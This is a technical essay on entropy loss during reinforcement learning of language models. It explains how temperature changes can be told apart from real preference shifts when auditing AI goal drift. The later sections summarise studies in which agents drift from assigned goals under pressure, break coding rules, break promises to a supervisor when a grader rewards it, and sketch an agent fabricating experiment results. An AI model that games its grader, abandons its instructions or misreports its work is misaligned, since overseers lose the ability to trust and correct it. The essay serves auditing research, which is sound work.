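### Designs that can separate the two

Hess and Rose's criticism applies to random differences between people, not to studies that link scale to something the researcher observes, such as the position of a question. Observing the cause doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity, since the train passengers' weights could all have shrunk together. But it's hard to believe that people came to care only a third as much about money, time, changing trains and comfort during a single interview, so the better explanation is that fatigue made their choices more random. This inference uses money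 as an anchor, because it assumes that a guilder mattered about as much to passengers at the end of the interview as at the start.

Hess and Rose also suggest adding a measurement other than choice, such as answers to questions about how engaged a person was in the survey. Fiebig and colleagues tried to explain scale using personal characteristics and task complexity, with little success.

Researchers can't use the same argument for anhedonia, because a general loss of interest in rewards is what they suspect. They need a comparison that anhedonia shouldn't affect, and effort may provide one. Robinson and Chase describe an experiment by Treadway and colleagues in which depressed people chose hard, well-paid tasks less often than healthy people did. If most healthy people accept such an offer and a patient consistently refuses it, a higher temperature alone can't explain the refusal, because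 it would only bring the patient's choices closer to an even split.

Patients might still dislike effort more rather than want money less. An experimenter could check by offering them a choice between an easy and a hard task for the same pay. If they avoid the hard task as often as healthy people do, the simplest explanation is that their temperature and dislike of effort are unchanged and they want the money less.

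## Entropy loss when language models are trained by reinforcement learning

A language model usually becomes much more predictable during reinforcement learning, even though nobody lowers a temperature. In a common set-up, the model writes several responses to each maths or coding problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each response with the right answer and 0 to the others. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely. Researchers call a rapid fall in policy entropy during this training *entropy collapse*. An observer who saw only that the responses were becoming more consistent could easily mistake entropy collapse for annealing.

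### Why likely responses become more likely

A response's *advantage* measures how much better it did than the model's average on the same problem. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, estimates the advantage from a group of responses by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It assigns this advantage to every token in the response and raises or lowers each token's logit accordingly.

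Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and only A is correct. The average reward is 0.67, so A has an advantage of 0.33 and B and C each have −0.67 (leaving out the division). An update that adds a tenth of the advantage to each logit raises A's share to 69%, and the entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.80. If only C is correct, the same rule raises C's share from 9% to 10%, and the entropy rises from 0.83 to 0.85.

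Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a general formula. If an update changes the logit of each action a by a small amount Δz(a), then

change in entropy ≈ −Cov( log π(a|s), Δz(a) )

where the covariance is taken over actions drawn from the policy. The derivation is short. Raising one logit changes the entropy H at a rate of −π(a)·(log π(a) + H), and −H is the average of log π, so adding up the effects of all the logits gives minus the covariance.

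The change in the logits, Δz, depends on the algorithm. Under natural policy gradient, which corrects for how sensitive the policy is to each parameter, Δz is the learning rate η times the advantage. Under ordinary policy gradient, Δz has an additional factor of π(a|s), because the model rarely samples unlikely actions and so rarely learns from them. The example above uses natural policy gradient. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is 0.28 when A is correct and −0.14 when C is, so at η = 0.1 the formula predicts entropy changes of −0.028 and +0.014, close to the actual ones.

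Entropy therefore falls when likely responses tend to do better than unlikely ones. This is usual, because a language model has already learned much before this training begins and is generally more confident where it is right. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger for easier problems.

The formula assumes that an update can move each logit independently, but in a neural network all the logits depend on the same weights. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives a version without this assumption, which includes the effect of reinforcing one token on the others. The simpler formula still does well in tests. When Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance and the fall in entropy followed very similar curves. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared successive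 checkpoints from 11 training runs and found that a covariance approximation predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, with a typical error of 13% in the size of the change.

### How far entropy falls

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters for 2,400 steps each. On average, 73% of the entropy loss came in the first 200 steps and 94% in the first 800. The first 200 steps also brought 76% of the improvement in accuracy. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, saw the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter maths model drop from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly within 50 steps.

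To find out which tokens cause the collapse, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same model on only some of them. The table gives averages over five maths tests:

| Training | Final entropy | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 20% | 68% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45% | 71% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42% | 68% |
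| Only tokens with advantages of zero or less | 0.88 | 43% | 73% |
| GRPO with a bonus when entropy falls below its starting level | 0.31 | 45% | 74% |

Tokens with positive advantages drive the collapse in entropy. When a sampled token has a positive advantage, the update raises its probability and lowers that of every other token. Because the model mostly samples tokens that were already likely, these updates concentrate probability on them. A negative advantage takes probability from likely tokens and spreads it over the rest.

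The last row also bears on a disagreement about whether models must lose entropy to perform better. Cui and colleagues found that accuracy R and entropy H closely fit the curve R = −a·exp(H) + b, where a and b depend on the model and the data. They concluded that models gain accuracy by losing entropy, up to a ceiling of b − a when no entropy is left, although they cautioned that the pattern may not be universal. Jin and colleagues got the same accuracy while keeping most of the entropy, so that loss can't be necessary in general.

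### Settings that preserve entropy

Some ordinary training settings have a large effect on entropy. GRPO stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved about 20% from its value when the model wrote the response. The upper limit mainly restricts unlikely tokens, since a token with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20%. When Jin and colleagues raised only the upper limit, to 28%, the final entropy was 0.54 instead of 0.018. Petrenko and colleagues traced part of the entropy collapse in some runs to the number format. Rounding probabilities to 16 bits makes increases look slightly larger than they are, so unlikely tokens reach the upper limit too soon.

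Other methods target the tokens that contribute most to entropy loss. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) finds that a small fraction of tokens dominates the covariance, and it shrinks their advantages. Cui and colleagues either drop the updates for some high-covariance tokens or penalise changes to their probabilities. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running their code, the penalty kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO did and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8 to 52.2.

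Xu and colleagues estimate whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescale the two groups so that their effects on entropy cancel. If the updates that lower entropy add up to 3 and those that raise it add up to 1, the method multiplies the first group by 0.5 and the second by 1.5. Petrenko and colleagues instead adjust the advantages or the clipping limits automatically to hold entropy near a target. Models trained this way also learned new tasks better afterwards.

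Low entropy isn't always a fault. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of many training runs, describes some in which entropy was low because the model had productively concentrated on good answers, and advises reading entropy alongside scores on held-out problems. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that a design that strengthens learning on high-entropy tokens often fails to remedy entropy collapse, because it magnifies changes in entropy.

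### Whether collapse acts like cooling

A fall in temperature multiplies every log-odds by the same number. A natural-gradient update instead adds something to each one:

new log-odds = old log-odds + η · (difference in advantage)

These agree only if the advantages increase in proportion to the log-probabilities. In general, we can split the change in the logits into a part proportional to log π, which is a pure temperature change, and a remainder uncorrelated with log π. The covariance formula counts only the first part, so the remainder, which contains the change in relative preferences, has no effect on entropy to a first approximation.

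In the example where A is correct, the update lowers entropy by about as much as a 6% fall in temperature would. But the update leaves the log-odds of B over C at 1, whereas the fall in temperature would have raised them to 1.07. An observer who tracked only entropy could not tell the update from a fall in temperature.

The difference grows with more training. If C is the correct answer, repeated updates raise the entropy until C's share reaches 36%, after about 17 updates. Entropy then falls towards zero as C takes over. A formula in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains the turn. If the updates so far have added η times a fixed advantage to each starting logit, entropy changes with η at a rate of

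−Cov( log π_start, advantage ) − η · Var( advantage )

with both terms calculated under the current policy. When C is correct, the first term is positive at the start, but the second eventually outweighs it. By the end, the model has gone from almost always preferring A over C to almost never doing so, and no change of temperature could reverse a one-off choice in that way.

### Token temperature and whole responses

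An operator can make a language model less random in two ways without changing the reward. One is to lower the sampling temperature T, which multiplies the log-odds between possible next tokens by 1/T at every step. The other is to raise the probability of each complete response to a power α above 1 and rescale so that the total is 1. This gives the *power distribution*, in which the log-odds between complete responses are α times larger.

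Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that sampling each token at temperature T = 1/α does not produce the power distribution. Their proof compares the weights that the two methods give a possible next token. The power distribution raises the probability of each completion containing that token to the power α and then adds the results, whereas token temperature adds the probabilities first and then raises the total to the power α.

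For example, suppose a model starts its answer with X 40% of the time and Y 60% of the time. X leads to a single response, and Y leads to three equally likely ones. With α = 2, the power distribution gives X a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and Y a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. Token temperature gives X the same weight but gives Y a weight of 0.6² = 0.36.

| | The response starting with X | Each response starting with Y |
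|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 20% |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 57% | 14% |
| Token temperature 0.5 | 31% | 23% |
| Token temperature 0.25 | 16% | 28% |

Lowering the token temperature makes the most likely response less likely. At T = 0.25, each of the other responses is more likely than it, so an auditor who compared complete responses would see a reversal caused entirely by the sampling software. The power distribution keeps the order of complete responses but changes the most likely first token from Y to X.

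Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, calculate the gap exactly. The log-odds of X over Y are higher under the power distribution than under token temperature by

(α − 1) · ( H_α(after Y) − H_α(after X) )

where H_α is the Rényi entropy, a variant of ordinary entropy, of the possible completions. For equally likely completions it is the logarithm of their number, so here the gap is log 3, or 1.10.

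The reversal has the same cause as in the room with eight useless buttons. Suppose a model's reward for each token is log p, where p is the token's original probability, and its objective also includes future entropy, weighted by a temperature λ. The model then produces complete responses in proportion to their original probabilities raised to the power 1/λ. The power distribution is therefore the one an entropy-regularised agent would follow after cooling from λ = 1 to 1/α. As λ falls, the variety of responses that Y offers adds less to Y's value. Lowering the token temperature rescales each choice without updating the value of what follows.

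### Tilting a reference policy by reward

Many developers also penalise the model for departing from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this training. The objective is then

average reward − κ · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where κ is the KL coefficient. To find the best policy, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/κ ) / Z

for each complete response y, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π\* into the objective turns it into κ log Z − κ · KL( π ‖ π\* ). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best policy, and its log-odds are

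log [ π\*(y)/π\*(y′) ] = log [ π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) ] + ( r(y) − r(y′) )/κ

With a uniform reference, the first term is zero and this is the ordinary softmax model with λ = κ. With any other reference, changing κ rescales only the departure from the reference policy, so it can reverse a preference. Suppose the reference gives one response 90% of the time and another 10%, and the second earns 1 more reward:

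| κ | Log-odds, majority over minority | Majority response | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2.20 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 77% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 55% | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | −1.80 | 14% | 0.41 |

The reward is the same in the last three rows. The preference reverses when κ falls below 1/log 9, about 0.46, because lowering κ increases the effect of the reward but leaves the reference log-odds unchanged. As κ decreases, entropy rises and then falls, and at κ = 0.25 it is still higher than in the reference policy. A reward gap of 4 at κ = 1 would also give the majority response a probability of 14%, so an observer who knows the reference policy can recover r/κ but not r or κ alone.

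Many recent training runs, including most of those by Cui and colleagues, have no KL penalty. Without one, longer training can cause a similar reversal. Each natural-gradient update adds η times the reward gap to the log-odds, so after n updates, nη replaces 1/κ. With η = 0.1, the majority response in the table would fall to 77% after ten updates and 14% after forty. Real networks follow this only roughly, but a model's preference can reverse during training without a change in reward.

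### Whether training only sharpens the model

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on responses that were already likely under the model. Karan and Du supported this view by sampling approximately from the power distribution of base models. Without using any reward, this method was nearly as accurate as GRPO-trained models on maths problems and more accurate on some other tasks.

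Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared the two more directly. They trained the same models either on a task reward, for correct answers, or on a sharpening reward, the log-probability of the response under the original model. They also tried sharpening without training, by power sampling and by beam search, which keeps several likely partial responses and extends them. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the percentages of correct answers were:

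| Method | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 23.0 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 65.8 | 30.7 |
| Beam search | 69.2 | 24.6 |
| Sharpening reward, stopped early | 63.5 | 25.2 |
| Sharpening reward, end of training | 19.6 | 10.4 |
| Task reward, end of training | 66.9 | 27.2 |

Training on the sharpening reward failed because every extra token lowers a response's log-probability, so the model learned to write responses that were too short. Even when Mittal and colleagues fixed the length used to calculate the log-probability, the model trained on this reward scored 60.0 on MATH-500 at the end of training, against 65.8 for the task reward with the same change. But on these two tests, sharpening without training did about as well as the task reward or better. The strongest evidence against the sharpening view comes from harder competition problems and a 4-billion-parameter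 model, where the task reward beat every form of sharpening, and power sampling and beam search did worse than ordinary sampling.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether power sampling works for the reason its supporters give. They found that practical samplers don't get close to the power distribution, and that picking the most likely of several responses often does about as well. They then trained models to match the distribution more faithfully. One 7-billion-parameter model improved on MATH-500 from 73.1% to 78.4%, compared with 75.4% from a lower token temperature, but another model collapsed into very short responses.

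Sharpening can therefore explain much of the improvement on problems that a model already solves fairly often, but the task reward adds some further improvement on harder ones. This fits the log-odds formula, since the reward can raise the probability of a correct response that was unlikely under the reference policy. The evidence comes from small models and mostly from maths.

Sharpening is also a special case of tilting by reward. Tomihari and Sato point out that if the reward is the log-probability of a response under the reference policy, the formula for π\* gives the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/κ. At κ = 1/3, this reward would quadruple the log-odds between complete responses, just as sharpening with a power of 4 would. An observer who sees the log-odds quadruple can't tell whether the model received this reward or an operator sharpened its responses without any reward.

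### Which log-odds to compare

Each operation needs its own version of the proportionality test:

| What may have changed | Log-odds that should change by a common factor |
|---|---|
| Token temperature | Between possible next tokens after the same text |
| Power α | Between complete responses to the same prompt |
| KL coefficient κ | Between complete responses, after subtracting the reference policy's log-odds |

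Auditors with access to the model's token probabilities can compare complete responses by choosing a fixed set of them and adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each. To test for a power using next-token log-odds instead, they need the corrected sequential test, which allows for a change in the value of what follows.

The wrong test can easily reject an unchanged reward. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. When κ falls from 1 to 0.5, the log-odds change as follows:

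| | B over A | C over A | B over A, minus reference | C over A, minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1.25 | −1.95 | 0 | 0 |
| κ = 1 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| κ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.05 | 2 | 4 |

The ordinary log-odds aren't proportional, and the preference between A and B reverses. Once the reference is subtracted, both log-odds double. With only two responses, this test, like the ordinary version, can detect only a change of direction.

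An auditor who doesn't have the reference policy can use a third date instead. The reference log-odds stay the same, so they cancel when the auditor subtracts one date's log-odds from the next date's. If κ falls again, to 0.25, the log-odds of B and C over A rise by 2 and 4, after rising by 1 and 2 between the first two dates. The two pairs of changes are proportional, as they should be if the relative rewards stayed the same.

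## Measuring goal drift when randomness also changes

Auditors look for goal drift within a single long run and across training. During a long run, an agent may stray from its instructions as news, requests and its own past actions accumulate in its context, the text it reads before each step. To look for drift across training, auditors compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages.

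An agent's choices can become more or less random both during a run and between checkpoints. During a run, the model's weights stay fixed and the operator usually leaves the sampling temperature alone, so only the growing context can change the randomness. Between checkpoints, the weights change, and reinforcement learning usually lowers policy entropy.

### A trading agent under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. These goals conflicted because the fast-growing stocks were also the heavy emitters. Over 30 quarters, the agent received news articles and emails that argued for the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score is the share of available money that the agent put into stocks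 suiting its goal in a baseline run without pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. Shares of 80% and 60% give a score of 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, four older models scored 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt reduced the scores significantly in every case. All the baseline runs used the forceful prompt, so the higher scores reflect the weaker instruction as well as the pressure.

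An increase in randomness alone can produce some drift on a score like this. The calculations that follow are illustrations, not estimates of what happened in the study. Suppose an agent picks a stock that suits its goal 95% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.94. If the temperature λ doubles, the log-odds halve to 1.47 and adherence falls to 81%. The measured drift is 0.14, although the agent's preferences have not changed.

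The way Arike and colleagues average their drift score also makes it rise with noise. They subtract each pressured run's score from its baseline, set negative differences to zero, and average over 20 random seeds. If the pressure does nothing and the differences follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, the average is about 0.4σ, because half the differences count as zero and the other half count in full. With σ = 0.1, an agent that hasn't drifted scores about 0.04, and if its noise doubles, it scores about 0.08. Keeping the negative values would bring both averages to about zero.

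This second effect can produce an average score of at most 0.25. The noisiest possible agent would invest either everything or nothing in suitable stocks, with equal chances, in every run. In a quarter of the comparisons, it would invest everything in the baseline run and nothing in the run under pressure, which scores 1. The other comparisons would score 0. Setting negative drift to zero therefore matters most for small scores.

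Greater randomness can also raise an agent's drift score by making its investments worse on average, but only up to a point. If the agent started near perfect adherence and ended up choosing between the two groups of stocks by coin toss, it would score about 0.5. If it also left money unspent a third of the time, it would score about 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9 when told to maximise profits, so they must have favoured the stocks their instructions ruled out. The two smaller models scored 0.5 to 0.6, which randomness could more easily explain.

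In another set of tests, the agent first pursued the other goal as a temporary step and then had to recognise when to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted most in these tests. If it had also been under pressure, it usually named something other than its assigned goal when asked afterwards what goal it was following, which a merely noisier agent would have no reason to do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had a positive score for its purchases in 240 runs. Any noise would have produced some positive scores, so this is good evidence of a steady policy.

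Arike and colleagues also replaced the agent's earlier messages with a meaningless sentence. Drift scores rose with the number of these messages, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their past behaviour. But an agent that only copied the sentence would have bought no stocks and received the maximum drift score. Incoherent behaviour therefore counts as goal drift, even if the agent hasn't adopted another goal.

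### Drift taken over from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Their score depends on what the agent holds at each step, with no baseline or clipping. It runs from 0, when everything is in suitable stocks, to 1, when everything is in unsuitable ones, so an even split scores 0.5. Apart from small fluctuations, all the newer models stayed at 0 for 30 steps under pressure.

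The models did less well when they took over a portfolio and conversation from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. Unclear instructions were part of the problem. With explicit instructions that the budget included existing holdings, GPT-5 mini went from imperfect to near-perfect adherence.

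In a further test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. The agents nearly always followed one of the two goals perfectly and very rarely mixed them, whereas a high temperature at each purchase would have produced mixed portfolios. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently pursued the old goal, so they failed because they changed their behaviour too little, not because they acted too randomly.

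The second environment was a hospital queue in which the agent had to put insured patients first, under pressure to treat the sickest first. The score is the proportion of pairs of patients in the wrong order, so a randomly ordered queue scores 0.5 on average. Most of the newer models had low scores, though their scores fluctuated more than in the trading test. Small differences between models are unreliable because each experiment had only five runs here and ten in the trading test.

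### Coding agents that break one rule more readily than its opposite

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in random order and one rule to follow throughout. The rule favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, and a paired experiment reversed the preference. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule. The researchers ran each experiment ten times and compared it with a version without the comments.

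GPT-5 mini broke the rule favouring speed in none of the runs at the start and in all of them by the ninth task. It hardly ever broke the opposite rule. When a rule required it to keep personal data identifiable, it never broke the rule without comments but almost always did with them. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way on privacy, giving it up under pressure.

The asymmetry is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an agent follows a rule it likes 99.9% of the time and a rule it dislikes 90% of the time. Doubling λ lowers these rates to 97% and 75%, so the agent seems to abandon mainly the rule it dislikes. But in a one-off choice, temperature can't explain a reversal like GPT-5 mini's move from 0% to 100% violations.

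A reversal still doesn't show that the agent's reward changed. Some of the comments were presented as legal notices, saying for example that outside auditors had found a critical privacy breach. An agent could reasonably treat such a notice as new information or as a newer instruction. If the context counts as part of the state, one unchanged reward function can explain the agent's behavior throughout the run.

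Saebo and colleagues used a second measure to help separate errors from decisions. A program checked whether the code broke the rule, and another language model looked for signs that the agent had broken it on purpose. When the rule favoured convenience and no comments argued against it, the program recorded more violations over time for two of the models, but the second check found no matching rise in deliberate violations. The researchers suggest that these violations were failures of ability.

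### Changes of manner in long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, measured changes in a model's manner rather than its objective, but the measurement problem is the same. They copied the conversation at various points in 57 real coding sessions. In each copy, they asked the model questions such as what its favourite programming language was, then discarded the copy so that the questions didn't affect the session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to an assistant's usual manner. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length.

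On one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than their control. The shift appeared early and did not build up steadily. In the larger test of all 57 sessions, the average gap was only 0.165 with the main judge, and its direction varied across five judges. The ranking of the models was more stable. In an extension from September 2026, Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

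A rise in temperature could produce gaps of this size. If a model gives an answer worth 3 points 95% of the time and one worth 0 otherwise, its average is 2.85. Doubling λ lowers the average to 2.44, a gap of 0.41. Ding and colleagues found almost no shift on plain factual questions for nearly all the models, but such questions can be too easy to reveal a change of temperature. A model that answers one correctly 99.99% of the time would still be right 99% of the time after λ doubled.

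### Values at different stages of training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training. At each checkpoint they asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and sampled five answers to each at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. The drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance.

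This score also changes when training only makes the policy less random. Suppose a model takes one of two stances 60% of the time. If training multiplies its log-odds by five, it takes that stance 88% of the time, a drift of 0.28. An observer might conclude that the model had formed a firm opinion, when it had the same mild preference at a fifth of the temperature.

Some results don't fit that account. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of training, teaches a model to imitate example answers. Training one Llama model on a set of real conversations raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points. Training the same starting model on a synthetic set raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points and left the neutral share almost unchanged. Sharpening would have strengthened whichever stance already led, so it can't explain both results. The drift matched the training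 data, in which 72% of the relevant examples in the first set were neutral and 67% in the second were supportive.

The next stage trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Standard datasets changed the model's stances little, because the two answers in a pair usually expressed similar values. Bhatia and colleagues then made pairs that differed clearly in stance. When the preferred answers supported immigration, training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the model's support by 53 points. When they reversed the labels, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition.

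Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the method, which they say learns most from preferred answers to which the starting model already gives high probability. Part of the difference may come from measuring drift in percentage points, because the same increase in log-odds can add fewer points when a stance starts out unlikely. For example, adding 2.5 to the log-odds raises a stance's probability by 49 points if it starts at 40%, but by only 34 points if it starts at 5%.

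Another method, PPO, left the stances almost unchanged on the same pairs but moved them more when the researchers lowered the KL coefficient κ. Two models can therefore differ in measured values because their developers chose different KL penalties, even if the training data rewarded the same stance equally.

### Reward-seeking at different stages of training

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model increasingly did what it believed was rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded one thing and the company's leadership wanted another, and a second copy on documents saying the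 reverse.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, and then could finish the job only by using it:

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A lower temperature alone can't explain the late checkpoint. The early checkpoint kept its promise more often than not in both conditions, so cooling would have made it break the promise less often in both. Cooling enough to produce the late difference of 4.2 would have lowered the rates of promise-breaking to about 9% and 0.2%.

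A mixed explanation is harder to exclude. The difference in log-odds grew 5.6 times, which could mean that the grader's weight in the model's reward grew 5.6 times. That weight could also have stayed the same while the temperature fell to 18% of its earlier value and the penalty for breaking promises separately shrank.

Højmark and colleagues found some evidence against this in a larger experiment on coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoint. Its tendency to side with users over leadership, or with either group over EU law, changed comparatively little. General sharpening should have multiplied all these differences by the same factor. But differences near zero are a weak check, because tripling a difference of 0.1 gives only 0.3.

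The model's style before it read any invented documents is a better check. If λ had fallen by a factor of five, a style the early checkpoint used 60% of the time would have risen to 88% in the late checkpoint. On short Python tasks, the late checkpoint's preferences for two of the three styles were only somewhat more extreme, and the third was already near its limit at every checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues used these figures to rule out a different problem, the behaviour of log-odds near 0% and 100%. The figures are also evidence against a large general fall in temperature, at least on these tasks.

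The researchers also tested several other explanations, such as longer reasoning and better recall of the documents. The growth remained when they compared only answers in which the model had recalled the documents correctly, although few of the early checkpoint's answers qualified.

### Whether the audits allow a check

Several of these results rule out a pure change of temperature because a preference reversed. For smaller shifts, an auditor would need the log-odds test, and most of the audits weren't designed for it:

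| Audit | What the agent chooses between | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | Two groups of stocks, or saving the money | 20 runs |
| Menon and colleagues | Two goals | 5 or 10 runs |
| Saebo and colleagues | Keeping or breaking a rule | 10 runs |
| Ding and colleagues | Any answer, scored from 0 to 3 | 1 answer per question on the main session, 3 in the larger test |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Three stances | 5 answers per question |
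| Højmark and colleagues | Two options | About 300 answers per fine-tuned copy and task |

Bhatia and colleagues come closest to separating the two changes, since three stances at two checkpoints give one restriction to test. When they trained with PPO on a standard dataset, support on climate change rose by 20 points, neutral answers fell by 18 and opposition fell by 1. If neutral was the most common stance beforehand and opposition the least common, cooling would have raised the neutral share and warming would have raised opposition. Neither rose, so temperature alone would not fit. But these figures average over 50 different questions, and averaging can make a change of temperature look like a change of relative reward. Five answers per question are too few to test each question separately. A model that takes a stance 80% of the time will take it in all five answers about a third of the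 time, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite.

Audits with two options can still be useful if the auditor assumes that a temperature change multiplies every item's log-odds by the same factor. Saebo and colleagues have released their agents' logs, and Ding and colleagues have released their individual scores, so other researchers could look for this pattern. The trading scores are harder to use because they combine purchases of different sizes. Arike and colleagues also list each model's version and context length but not its sampling temperature.

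### An audit that separates the two

A better audit would use the same items at every date and proceed as follows:

1. Give each item at least three options, including one that would reveal a worrying goal.
2. Sample each item many times, or read the probabilities of fixed answers directly from the model. Record the sampling temperature.
3. Include reference items that have nothing to do with the suspected drift. The model should pick its favourite option in roughly 75% to 95% of samples, so that a change of temperature would show.
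4. Vary the stakes on some items, for example by changing how much the agent gains from breaking a rule.
5. Report the entropy of each item beside a drift score that keeps negative values.
6. Run the log-odds test on each kind of item, and then test whether one factor fits them all.

During a long run, the auditor can copy the conversation at several points, as Ding and colleagues did, and sample answers to a set of questions from the copies. The auditor can then ask the same questions in a fresh conversation as a baseline.

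Suppose an agent has to write up an experiment. It can report the real results, leave the report unfinished or make up better results. An audit might find one of two changes:

| | Real results | Unfinished | Made up | Entropy | Favourite option on a reference item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.22 | 90% |
| Temperature doubles | 76% | 16% | 8% | 0.70 | 75% |
| Making up results becomes more attractive | 76% | 3% | 20% | 0.64 | 90% |

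(The last row adds up to 99 because of rounding.) Honest reporting falls by 19 points and entropy roughly triples in both cases, so neither measure distinguishes them. Doubling the temperature halves the log-odds of real results over both an unfinished report and made-up results. In the last row, the log-odds over an unfinished report stay at 3.17, while those over made-up results fall from 4.55 to 1.33. With 100 samples at each date in these proportions, the test for a change in relative rewards would give a statistic of about 12, against a threshold of 3.84. The reference item supports the same conclusion.

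Sampling takes most of the compute. Twenty items at three levels of stakes, with 100 samples each at two dates, need 12,000 responses, which is manageable for short questions. If each response required a fresh run of 100,000 tokens, the audit would use 1.2 billion tokens. Copying saved conversations avoids generating them again, but 100 copies of one conversation provide little information about other conversations. Ten copies from each of ten runs would be more informative, though the analysis should account for similarities between copies of the same run. Reading the probabilities directly takes much less compute, but it doesn't work well when the model reasons at length before answering.

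Even this audit would miss uniform growth in every reward, or a new preference for an outcome that no item offers. A model may also recognise the test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's wishes in the prompt, some models treated them as a trap and sided with the users or the company instead. This is one reason the researchers used fine-tuning to change the models' beliefs. But that requires a lot of training, since the coding-style experiment needed 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint.

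### When a sharper policy is more dangerous

An auditor who finds that only the temperature fell can't conclude that the agent is as safe as before. A lower temperature makes an agent follow its preferences more reliably, whether those preferences are good or bad.

Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, and at each step the agent prefers to continue but does so only 90% of the time. It completes the plan in 35% of attempts. If its temperature halves while its reward stays the same, it continues 98.8% of the time at each step and completes the plan in 88% of attempts. An audit that rarely tested ten steps in a row could miss most of this increase, because the rate at each step rises by less than nine percentage points.

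Menon and colleagues raise a similar concern about agents that resist drift. They argue that agents' inability to keep to a goal over a long context currently limits the harm they could do through deception or manipulation. An agent with a good drift score would lack that limit, so it could do more harm if it were pursuing the wrong goal.
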